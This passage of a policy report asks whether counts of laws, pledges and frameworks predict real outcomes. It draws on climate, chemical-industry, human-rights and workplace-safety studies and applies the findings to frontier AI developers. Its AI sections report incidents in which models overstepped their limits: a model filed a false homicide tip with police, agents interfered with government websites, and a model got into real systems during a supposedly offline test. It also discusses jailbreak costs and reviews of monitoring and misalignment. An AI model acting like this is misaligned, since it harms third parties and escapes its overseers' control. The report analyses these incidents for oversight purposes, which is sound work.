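The main objection is that a country whose voters start to care about the climate may pass more laws and also cut emissions for other reasons. The regression removes some of this problem by comparing each country with itself over time, so permanent differences such as sunshine drop out, and by allowing for trends that affect every country, such as cheaper solar panels. The laws also had much less effect on greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, which is reassuring because the laws mostly concern energy and those gases come mainly from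 farming and land use. Eskander and Fankhauser argue that the variety of the laws and the delay before they take effect make a spurious correlation unlikely. That seems too confident, because a change in public opinion within one country could produce the same pattern.

The count also includes many entries that seem to have done nothing. About 40 percent of the database consists of acts passed by parliaments, and the rest are executive orders issued by governments, many of them mainly aspirational. Eskander and Fankhauser estimated the effects of the two types separately:

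| | Effect on CO₂ per unit of GDP, first three years | Effect after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Each parliamentary act | −1.2% | −2.5% |
| Each executive order | −0.2%, not statistically significant | −0.3%, not statistically significant |

With all laws counted together, the regression explained 21.4 percent of the changes in emissions within countries, including the part explained by its economic and weather variables. Counting acts and orders separately raised this to 22.5 percent. The figure was still 22.5 percent without the orders, which made up more than half of the database, so counting only acts predicted emissions slightly better than counting all laws together.

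Enforcement seems to matter too. In another version of their analysis, Eskander and Fankhauser multiplied each law by a score from 0 to 1 for how well the country upheld the rule of law in the year the law passed. An older law was then associated with a 2.4 percent fall in emissions in the country with the highest score (0.9), but only 0.3 percent in the country with the lowest (0.1). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because multiplying by the score assumes that a law's effect rises in proportion to the score. The weighted count explained the same 21.4 percent of the variation as the plain count, with one fewer variable.

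### Sixty-three large reductions

A second group of climate researchers, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024), started from emissions instead of laws. In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, they examined about 1,500 policies in 41 countries. They looked for large, sudden drops in a country's emissions compared with emissions elsewhere, then checked which policies had started around that time. They found 63 successful interventions, which together cut emissions by 0.6 to 1.8 billion tonnes. The OECD's *What works* (2025), which summarises the study, reports that mixes of policies reduced emissions more effectively than single policies.

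Michael Grubb, an energy researcher at University College London, offered an explanation for why the study found only 63 successes among 1,500 policies. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of 1,500 climate policies*, he called the study the most sophisticated to date, but said that a search for large breaks misses the combined effect of thousands of smaller measures. If he is right, the low number of successes doesn't contradict the count's finding that the average law has an effect.

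Suppose, for example, that a country passes one law a year for twenty years, and each cuts emissions by 1 percent. The weather and the economy also move emissions up or down by about 5 percent a year. No single year would show a break, but by the end the laws would have cut emissions by 18 percent (1 − 0.99²⁰). A search for breaks would find no successful policies, while a regression on the number of laws could detect their combined effect.

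Both studies can therefore be right about what they measured. But small laws may not explain the whole gap between 5.9 billion tonnes in a single year and at most 1.8 billion in total. The study that counted laws may also have credited them with reductions that had other causes. A government choosing which policies to copy will learn more from the 63 large reductions, since an average over 1,092 laws doesn't identify the ones that worked.

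### Number and intensity

Policy researchers distinguish the number of policies a country has, often called density, from the intensity of those policies. Knill, Schulze and Tosun made the distinction for environmental rules in 2012. In 2015 Schaffrin, Sewerin and Seubert developed a way to score the intensity of climate policies on six features: objectives, scope, integration with other policies, budget, implementation and monitoring. Baker (2020) used both groups' concepts in a Policy Effort Index, which coders build from the text of national policy documents. This approach is close to strength coding, though a budget gives some information about a government's capacity to act that the wording of a rule doesn't.

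The OECD's Environmental Policy Stringency index depends less on coders' judgement. It covers about 40 countries from 1990 onwards and scores instruments such as carbon taxes and limits on power plant emissions from 0 to 6, based on how strict they are compared with those of other countries and years. A count would treat carbon taxes of $5 and $100 a tonne as one policy each, but the index gives the second a much higher score. OECD economists have linked higher scores to lower emissions, especially in industries that burn a lot of fossil fuel.

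The evidence on carbon prices also suggests that intensity matters. According to the OECD, carbon pricing has not consistently reduced emissions from electricity in developing countries, partly because the prices were too low. A count of policies would have included these carbon prices regardless of their level.

These studies don't prove that intensity predicts emissions better than number does, because they cover different countries and years and their results aren't directly comparable. A fair test would put both measures into one regression on the same emissions and see which still had an effect. The closest example in these studies is Eskander and Fankhauser's split between acts and orders, in which a crude measure of legal force improved the prediction by about one percentage point.

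The stringency index is also easier to score than an AI equivalent would be, because environmental rules often use comparable units, such as dollars per tonne for a tax. An AI rule could require a number of weeks of outside testing or set a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, but few do, so a stringency score for AI has to rely much more on judgement.

### A voluntary programme in the chemical industry

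The AI pledges have more in common with Responsible Care, a programme that the US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched in October 1989. The industry's reputation had sunk after accidents such as the Bhopal disaster in India, which killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing pollution, for example, but let each company choose its own target. Members assessed their own progress, no outsider had to verify it, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

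King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic-release reports that US factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

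Companies that joined were dirtier than comparable companies that stayed out. Membership did not make them improve faster, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, so the study is better evidence that the programme did no good than that it did harm.

The size of the gap between members and non-members depends on the unit of analysis. After the programme began, non-members' yearly rate of reducing emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by 2. With individual facilities as the unit, the rate rose by about 13 points for non-members and about 6 for members.

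King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members by drawing campaigners' and customers' attention to them. If so, comparing members with non-members would miss part of the programme's benefit. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier at the start.

In 2013 Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that membership in the programme reduced accidents at chemical plants. The same signature can therefore be a poor guide to one kind of harm, such as toxic releases, and a useful guide to another. This is a reason to choose the outcome before testing an indicator, since a researcher who tries several outcomes will often find one that fits.

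Programmes with outside audits have a better record. To be certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, a company needs an independent auditor to confirm that it complies. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied about 3,000 US facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than others did. The "weak swords" are audits that checked the management system but whose findings were not published. Companies that already plan to clean up may be more likely to seek a certificate. Potoski and Prakash adjusted for this, but no adjustment can rule it out as an explanation.

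King later reached a similar view about audits. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and that effective ones draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. A count of AI pledges would therefore be more informative if it included only those with an independent check, though very few would remain.

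### Human rights treaties

Governments also sign promises that nobody enforces. Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, studied 166 countries over nearly forty years in five areas: genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. She estimated how each country would behave given its wealth, wars, population, level of democracy and record the year before, then tested whether countries that had ratified a treaty did better than estimated.

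Hathaway found no statistically significant relationship between ratification and practice for most of the human rights treaties open to every country. Countries that ratified the conventions on genocide and torture had worse practices than expected, although each result appeared in only one of the two versions of the analysis. Fully democratic countries that ratified did better than expected on genocide, women's representation and one measure of civil liberties, but worse on torture. Hathaway's method mostly shows the direction of these relationships and gives little information about their size.

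Her explanation is that a treaty both binds a government to act and lets it express a position. If other countries reward a government for joining and nobody monitors its conduct, ratifying can relieve the pressure on it to change. An AI safety pledge could do the same for a company that wants to avoid regulation.

Hathaway acknowledged two other possible explanations. Countries with worse records may be more likely to ratify, and observers may know more about abuses in countries that have ratified. Later work suggested that the measurement problem was more serious. *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017) presents evidence that monitoring agencies have held governments to stricter standards over time, which hides real improvements. After correcting for this, it finds that ratification is associated with better practice.

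Better monitoring can make abuse appear to rise when it has fallen. Suppose a government commits 100 serious abuses in one year and 80 in a year two decades later, after ratifying a treaty. If monitors record 40 percent of the abuses in the first year and 75 percent in the second, the recorded total rises from 40 to 60. A study based on these records would conclude that abuse had increased by half, although it had fallen by a fifth. Reports of AI incidents may similarly rise because more laws require companies to file them.

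Simmons (2009), in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, objects to looking for one average effect. Using statistics and case studies, she found that treaties improved practices on average, but that the effect depended on domestic politics. Stable democracies already protected most of the rights, and people in stable autocracies couldn't safely demand them. Treaties against torture and repression helped most in the countries in between, where people had a reason to organise and some chance of success.

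She describes three ways this happens. Ratification puts an issue on the national agenda, gives lawyers something to cite in court, and gives campaigners a public promise to hold the government to. In Israel, for instance, a small rights group used the Convention against Torture to argue before the Supreme Court that "moderate physical pressure" during interrogations was illegal. The Midas Project has used OpenAI's safety framework in a similar way, though so far not in court.

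Researchers still disagree about where treaties help. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost!*, argue that treaties work best in stable or consolidating democracies or where civil society is strong, and may fail in the most abusive states. Their argument fits Simmons' account of the role of campaigners, but not her view that treaties add little in stable democracies. Governments also choose which treaties to ratify, as Simmons accepts, so some of the apparent benefit may come from countries that were ready to improve anyway.

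Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises a meta-analysis that pooled earlier studies and found that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that enforcement mechanisms could make the other treaties more effective. A count of ratifications that leaves out enforcement would probably predict results poorly in most areas.

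### Does a good safety culture predict fewer accidents?

Specialists in industrial safety classify indicators by when they change. A lagging indicator, such as the number of injuries last year, records harm that has already happened. A leading indicator, such as the share of overdue repairs, changes before harm happens and can give a warning.

The most researched leading indicator is safety climate, which means employees' perceptions of their employer's safety policies, procedures and practices. Researchers measure it by surveying employees, not by counting rules or scoring their wording, so an employer with an excellent manual can get a poor result if staff think managers ignore it.

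A 2006 meta-analysis by Clarke found a correlation of −0.33 between safety climate and injuries that occurred after the survey, so a better climate went with fewer injuries. Safety climate accounted for roughly 11 percent of the variation in injuries (the square of the correlation). This is enough to make the survey worthwhile, but a company with a good score could easily have many injuries in a given year.

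Some studies had compared the survey with earlier injuries, which is little help in judging whether it predicts later ones. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) found that, at the level of whole organisations or work groups, past injuries predicted safety climate better than safety climate predicted future injuries. People who have seen a colleague get hurt are likely to think less of their employer's safety procedures. In *Leading and lagging*, Payne and colleagues (2010) argue that safety climate can and should be both a leading and a lagging indicator. That is reasonable, but only a test against later accidents can show that safety climate predicts them.

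Beus and colleagues also found that surveys produced inflated correlations when they included material outside the definition of safety climate, such as how dangerous the job itself is. Firefighting, for example, is risky however well the fire service is run. Safety climate scores were less strongly related to later injuries when injuries were counted over a longer period, so a score needs regular updating. The most robust predictor of injuries was whether staff thought management was committed to safety.

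Even the injury figures are unreliable. A US government audit suggested that employees leave up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses unreported, for instance because they fear punishment or losing a bonus. A company that frightens its staff could therefore have a poor safety climate but few recorded injuries, which would make the survey look like a worse predictor than it is.

Other research supports measuring factors close to the behaviour itself. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009), another meta-analysis, found that knowledge of safety and motivation to work safely had the strongest relationships with safe behaviour, closely followed by safety climate. However, *Predicting Construction Safety Performance* (Alruqi) describes the relationships between leading and lagging indicators in current academic research as inconsistent.

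### How Doing Business ended

All these studies tested indicators that governments and companies had little reason to manipulate. The World Bank's *Doing Business* reports show what can happen when governments have a reason to manipulate scores. From 2003, the bank scored countries on how easy their regulations made it to run a business, and it later ranked them by their combined scores. Local lawyers and other experts estimated, for example, how many days a standard company would need to get a construction permit. Countries scored better if their rules demanded less, which is the reverse of a strength score.

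The ranking became very influential. India's government set a target of reaching the top 50, and the country rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 one. Reforms made to improve a country's rank can be useful, but a government with that aim has most reason to change the procedures the index covers, whether or not those are the ones that hold companies back.

The scores were also a poor guide to what companies experienced. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) found that the legal estimates of how long procedures took did not summarise even modestly well the times managers reported in surveys for the same kinds of procedure. Where officials rarely enforced strict rules, companies made individual deals with those officials. This finding is the most direct warning in these fields against coding the text of AI laws and treating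 the result as a measure of practice.

The World Bank suspended its Doing Business reports in 2020 after finding irregularities in the data, and ended them in September 2021. An investigation by the law firm WilmerHale found that staff, under pressure from senior leaders, had altered China's data for the 2018 edition, which moved the country from 85th to 78th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive and later head of the International Monetary Fund, disputed the findings about her role, and the fund's board kept her in the job.

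The economist Charles Goodhart argued in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control behaviour. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Eskander and Fankhauser estimate that nine additional climate laws are associated with emissions about 15 percent lower in the long run. But a parliament could add nine laws to its count by splitting one existing law into ten, without changing what power stations have to do. The estimate holds only as long as countries pass laws for reasons other than raising their count, and it would soon become useless if countries were rewarded for having the most laws.

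Strength scores are only somewhat harder to game in this way, because a company that knows the criteria can add a paragraph on each to its safety framework. The *Doing Business* scandal also involved a different weakness, since the people under pressure worked for the index's own publisher. Better criteria would not have fixed that, but open data and independent coders might have.

### Which conditions hold for frontier developers?

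Counting worked for climate laws under conditions that are mostly missing for frontier AI:

| Condition in the climate study | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|
| 133 countries observed for 18 years | About ten companies, with most of the rules less than two years old |
| A physical outcome that researchers can measure separately from the laws | No agreed equivalent |
| Laws that mostly concern one subject, energy | Tallies that mix frontier safety with deepfakes and research funding |
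| Many acts of parliament, in countries that often enforce them | A few binding laws, with little enforcement so far |
| Little reward for raising the count | Companies and governments cite signatures as evidence of responsibility |

Researchers can avoid mixing subjects by counting only rules that bind frontier developers, but they can do much less about the small number of companies. Suppose seven of eight developers sign a pledge, and the one that refuses has the worst safety record. If the pledge made no difference and each company was equally likely to come last, the company that refused would still come last one time in eight.

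An even split would be more informative. If four companies signed and all four then had better records than the four that didn't, luck would produce that result only one time in 70, because there are 70 ways to choose four companies out of eight. But companies decide for themselves whether to sign, so the result wouldn't show whether the pledge made them safer or the safer ones signed it. Researchers can get more data by studying each company's many model releases, but these aren't independent cases because they share the company's staff and habits.

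A closer precedent for frontier AI is the US nuclear power industry, which also had few companies. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that the political scientist Joseph Rees credits with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had the support of an informed regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice shared its own assessment of a plant with the commission, which did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. Government regulation also limited competition between the companies. Frontier AI developers, however, compete fiercely, and no AI regulator has yet used a company's own safety assessment to stop a model.

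## Which indicators would predict safer frontier AI development?

There are too few frontier developers for a study like the one on climate laws, but researchers can compare how the same companies score on different measures. The Future of Life Institute's index for summer 2026 gives nine companies separate grades for their safety frameworks and for current harms. If strong frameworks make companies safer, companies with better framework grades should tend to have better grades for current harms.

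### Do better frameworks go with fewer harms?

| Company | Safety Frameworks | Rank | Current Harms | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | 1 | B- | 1 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2 | C | 2.5 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 3 | C | 2.5 |
| Meta | C- | 4 | D- | 6.5 |
| xAI | D | 5 | F | 8.5 |
| Z.ai | D- | 6.5 | C- | 4.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 6.5 | C- | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek | F | 8.5 | D- | 6.5 |
| Mistral | F | 8.5 | F | 8.5 |

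(Companies with the same grade share the average of the ranks they would have taken.)

Spearman's rank correlation, calculated for this reference from the published grades, is about 0.74 for all nine companies and about 0.06 for the six below the top three. A value of 1 means two rankings match exactly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

The gap arises because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind beat each of the other six companies in both columns. Among those six, the framework grade barely predicts the harms grade. In the eleven pairs with no tie in either column, the company with the better framework grade has the better harms grade six times and the worse one five times. xAI has published a framework but failed on current harms, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published one and each got a C-. Reviewers marked xAI down over reports that people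 had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of others, including children.

The correlation of 0.74 may therefore mean that good frameworks help, or only that three rich companies with large safety teams do better at most things. The estimate is also very uncertain. With only nine companies, the rough 95 percent interval runs from 0.12 to 0.94, so the relationship could be weak or nearly perfect.

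The two columns are also not independent, because the same panel graded both from evidence it received on the same day. A reviewer who admires a company's framework may grade its record more generously.

The harms column also measures things other than harm. Four of its nine indicators are safety benchmarks, and three cover privacy, watermarks and whether customers can remove a model's safeguards by retraining it. The other two cover serious incidents, including how the company responded, and military use, including the policies that govern it. One reviewer called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". Safety frameworks deal with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so they mostly don't cover the incidents that lowered grades, such as suicides after conversations with chatbots.

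### Four models under the same attacks

In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested how well four models' safeguards withstood attempts to get help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. This is closer to measuring what frameworks are for. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

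| Model | Framework grade, 2026 | SaferAI framework score, 2025 | Cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | B- | 34% | None found; estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | C+ | 33% | None found; estimated above $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | C | 20% | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | D | 16% | $58 for all domains |

Both sets of framework scores put the companies in the right order. SaferAI's are more interesting because it published them a year before the test, which makes them the nearest thing the field has to a successful forecast. But even if the scores had nothing to do with safeguards, there would be a one-in-six chance that the two highest scorers were the two companies whose models held up in the test. Another possible explanation is that the companies with better frameworks spent more on both frameworks and safeguards.

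The grades poorly reflect how much harder one developer's model is to break than another's. OpenAI is graded one step above Google DeepMind on frameworks and level with it on current harms, but breaking OpenAI's model cost at least 45 times as much as breaking Google DeepMind's.

An average across companies would be even more misleading. Counting the two strong models at $14,000 each and Gemini at $300, the four average about $7,000, but an attacker who doesn't care which model to use needs only $58. Public safety depends most on the least protected widely available model that is capable enough to be dangerous.

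The two strong models withstood the particular attacks FAR.AI ran, but FAR.AI doesn't certify them as secure. Its headline costs assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

### Why few harms so far prove little

Waiting to count harms would be simpler but could mislead. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe of the kind that safety frameworks describe, and a company could cite this as proof that its safeguards work.

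METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what is wrong with that argument. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

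The arithmetic is easy to see in an invented case. Let

expected catastrophes = attempts × chance that the model is capable enough × chance that safeguards fail.

Suppose two companies' models each make 100 attempts a year to cause a catastrophe. One company's safeguards fail 10 percent of the time and the other's fail 90 percent of the time. If the models have only a 0.1 percent chance of being capable enough to succeed, the companies can expect 0.01 and 0.09 catastrophes a year, and both will very likely report none. If that chance rises to 50 percent, the expected numbers become 5 and 45. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the companies' earlier clean records.

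A safeguard can also be missing without anyone outside the company noticing. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons were off for eleven months in its exchanges with contractors. If no contractor misused the model in that time, it was not because of the filters.

### What a leading indicator has to do

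A useful indicator should be visible before serious harm happens, cost a company something to fake, differ between companies, and bear on a real decision, such as whether to release a model. Six candidates do fairly well, though none passes all four tests outright:

| Candidate | Visible before harm? | Costly to fake? | Differs between companies? | Tied to a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing with real access and freedom to publish | Yes | Yes, if the tester controls the text | Yes | Only if testing ends before use begins |
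| Independent review of risk reports | Yes | Yes, if the reviewer sees the evidence | Yes | Weakly, because reviews arrive late |
| Cost of defeating safeguards | Yes | Yes, if some attacks stay secret | Yes, more than a hundredfold | Not yet |
| Time from incident to detection to disclosure | After small incidents, before large ones | Partly | Not known | Weakly |
| Releases delayed or changed by a threshold | Yes | The delay is, the stated reason isn't | Too few cases | Yes |
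| Who can halt a release | Yes | Not until someone uses the power | Yes | Yes |

### The terms of outside testing

A checklist that asks whether a company uses outside testers will record "yes" for very different arrangements. METR examined Anthropic on three sets of terms within about two months:

| METR's work, 2026 | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1, published 1 September | The model for ten business days, benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | Review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |
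| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October | The internal risk report only | Veto or redact it, though it redacted nothing |
| Assessment of how far AI is speeding up research, 5 November | Extensive non-public data | Redact non-public information, which it did heavily |

The terms of the first come from METR (2026), which did the work without payment. On the third, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

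Counting redactions would therefore rank these reviews backwards. Jurkovic and colleagues made no redactions, but they described their work as relatively lightweight, and a reviewer who sees little confidential material has little to redact. It is better to record who pays for each review, what the tester can see, who controls the text, and whether the test ends before anyone relies on the model.

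Anthropic has since loosened its terms. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reported that from 15 October six METR staff got company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk team. The article also reported that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, noted that the arrangement raises questions about independence. Working inside a company lets testers see more, but it also gives them more to lose if the company ends the arrangement.

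Less data is available on the other companies. The Future of Life Institute found that almost none of the nine companies has its safety tests independently reviewed, and that Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their outside testers. None of the nine ran a controlled trial of how much its flagship model would help people cause harm.

Timing is a weakness even at companies that test a lot. OpenAI told the institute that its external testing was complete only after some period of broad internal use. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic staff were heavily using an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. An indicator that starts from the release date will miss this internal use. METR (2026) argues that assessing a whole company periodically is much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing each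 model when it goes on sale.

Outside testers can also find trouble that nobody was looking for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute published its own report on 4 August, more than two months before the company's analysis. (The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards against cyberattacks were off, so the rate doesn't show how the released models behave.)

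### Reviewing a company's case for safety

Reviewing a company's argument about a model is a different task from testing the model, and such reviews have produced some of the most useful evidence available. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports at least five times since METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's case that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative. Without other evidence, including its own tests, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

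The August report also received a mixed review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. SiliconANGLE describes the threshold in the report as a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic said it had not reached that threshold, though with less confidence than before.

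A record of whether the reviewer agreed with the company would leave all this out, because METR broadly accepted the overall risk level each time. The record needs separate entries for the conclusion, the evidence and any threshold. It should also name the reviewer. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a review by Claude of the misalignment assessment, which a careless coder might count as a second opinion.

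These reviews come too late to affect the decisions they concern. METR published its view of the July models on 5 November, 113 days after the date it was assessing. Coverage is also narrow. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which leaves out five of the nine companies in the index.

### The price of breaking safeguards

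The cost of defeating safeguards is the most promising indicator, because an outsider can measure it before anyone gets hurt and a company can't improve it by rewriting a document. FAR.AI's results cover four of the nine companies, but there is no comparable figure for Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral.

A company could promise not to release a model if an outside team finds a universal jailbreak for less than $10,000, and anyone could then see whether it kept the promise. None of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI scored in 2025 tied a decision to such a number.

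If the cost of breaking a model became a target, developers would be tempted to defend against the known attacks and neglect others, an example of Goodhart's law. FAR.AI withheld some attacks and plans to update its standard as attacks and defences change. The updates will make scores from different years hard to compare, since a model could become cheaper to break only because the attacks improved. Researchers should therefore compare models tested in the same round.

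The dollar figures reflect what it would cost an attacker with FAR.AI's own tools to find a jailbreak, not how much damage the attacker could then do. They also cover only misuse by people. A model that is very hard to jailbreak might still act against its developer's wishes, so the figures can't replace the reviews of misalignment.

### How long an incident stays hidden

When a model does something it shouldn't, it matters how quickly the developer finds out and tells others. The time to discovery is a fair test of monitoring, but the time to disclosure depends mostly on the company's willingness to disclose.

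*Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic reported on 9 October 2026. During an automated test on randomly selected web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a police form with an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The tip was dated 18 July, 83 days before the public learned of it. The police, whose system had marked the tip as spam, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) notes that the same report described interference with other government websites. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

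Another incident took far longer to find, about seven months. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into a real organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test that was supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it. Staff came across the relevant transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR, and Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 September, a few weeks later at most. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

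That case makes outside review look more valuable, since preparing for it exposed a gap in the company's own search. It also shows that average detection time can be misleading, because a company that searches its old logs thoroughly will find old incidents and appear slow. If Anthropic had never looked again, the January incident would not be on its record, and its average detection time would be shorter.

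To reduce this problem, the record should note who found each incident and whether they found it through routine monitoring or a later search. A company that usually finds its own incidents has better monitoring than one that hears about them from victims, as OpenAI allegedly did with the attack on Hugging Face. No public source seems to collect these dates for all nine companies, and legal reporting deadlines cover only the most serious incidents.

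### Delays, and the power to impose them

A threshold that changes a release has clearly constrained someone. The known cases are few, and nobody appears to keep a systematic count.

X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model, which had crossed the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #181* that Astra was still on track for a wide release, and OpenAI has since released it. Another issue of *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that on 18 August OpenAI said it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems. The slowdown was a response to an accident, the attack on Hugging Face, whereas the Astra pause followed a test result.

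Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists delaying the company's Mythos model among the safety measures that cost it money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the measures on the list were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act in several cases. Amodei accepts that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each measure. Although a delay is expensive to fake, a company can easily misstate the reason for it. If it is short of computing power or has found an embarrassing bug, it can call the wait a safety review.

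A convincing entry would name the threshold, show that the company had published it before the test, and state what changed, for how long, and what allowed work to resume. By that standard, the Astra pause looks like a fairly good case, though without the details nobody can tell whether OpenAI held back anything important. Delays that governments impose belong in a separate list because they are evidence about the government's power, not about the companies' thresholds. Examples are the US Commerce Department's suspension of Fable 5 and the similar restrictions that the Future of Life Institute says later applied to OpenAI's Sol.

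A company may have zero delays because it ignores its thresholds or because its models never reached them. The share of threshold crossings that changed a decision is a more useful measure.

It is easier to find out who can halt a release, at least on paper. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute couldn't identify a body at Google DeepMind that can stop a deployment independently of the executives. One of its reviewers found no board power over deployment in Meta's framework, and another found no defined decision-maker in xAI's.

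These differences are real, but a company could close the gap by adding a sentence to its framework. An internal safety body's power to block a launch becomes credible when the body uses it over the objections of people who want to launch. There seems to be no public record of this happening at any of the nine companies. An outside reviewer could ask for the minutes of release decisions and report how often safety staff objected and what happened next.

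### When the more open company looks worse

Several of these indicators rely on incidents that companies disclose, which can punish openness. Suppose one company monitors its models closely and publishes everything it finds, while another looks less and publishes a third of what it finds. In this invented example, outsiders such as researchers and victims also discover ten incidents at each company by themselves:

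| | Open company | Closed company |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 20 | 60 |
| Incidents the company detected | 16 | 18 |
| Incidents it disclosed | 16 | 6 |
| Incidents outsiders found | 10 | 10 |
| Of those, already on the company's list | 8 | 1 |
| Estimated total | 16 ÷ 0.8 = 20 | 6 ÷ 0.1 = 60 |

The open company had a third as many incidents as the other company, but an index that counted disclosures would show it having nearly three times as many.

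The last row corrects for incomplete incident lists with a method biologists use to estimate animal populations. If eight of the ten incidents that outsiders found were already on the open company's list, that list probably covers about 80 percent of all its incidents. The closed company's list covers only about 10 percent. Dividing the number of incidents on each list by its coverage estimates the true total.

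Real data would be messier. The method assumes that outsiders are equally likely to find an incident whether or not the company has listed it. In practice, the company and outsiders will both notice the conspicuous incidents, which makes the list look more complete than it is and the estimate of total incidents too low. Readers would still learn more from the overlap than from the raw count.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists some of the company's August disclosures, including an episode in which unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources, and training on misaligned behaviour during a production run. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic also raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of incidents. A company that investigated nothing could have left its estimate unchanged. OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control, by contrast,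 became public through a lawsuit.

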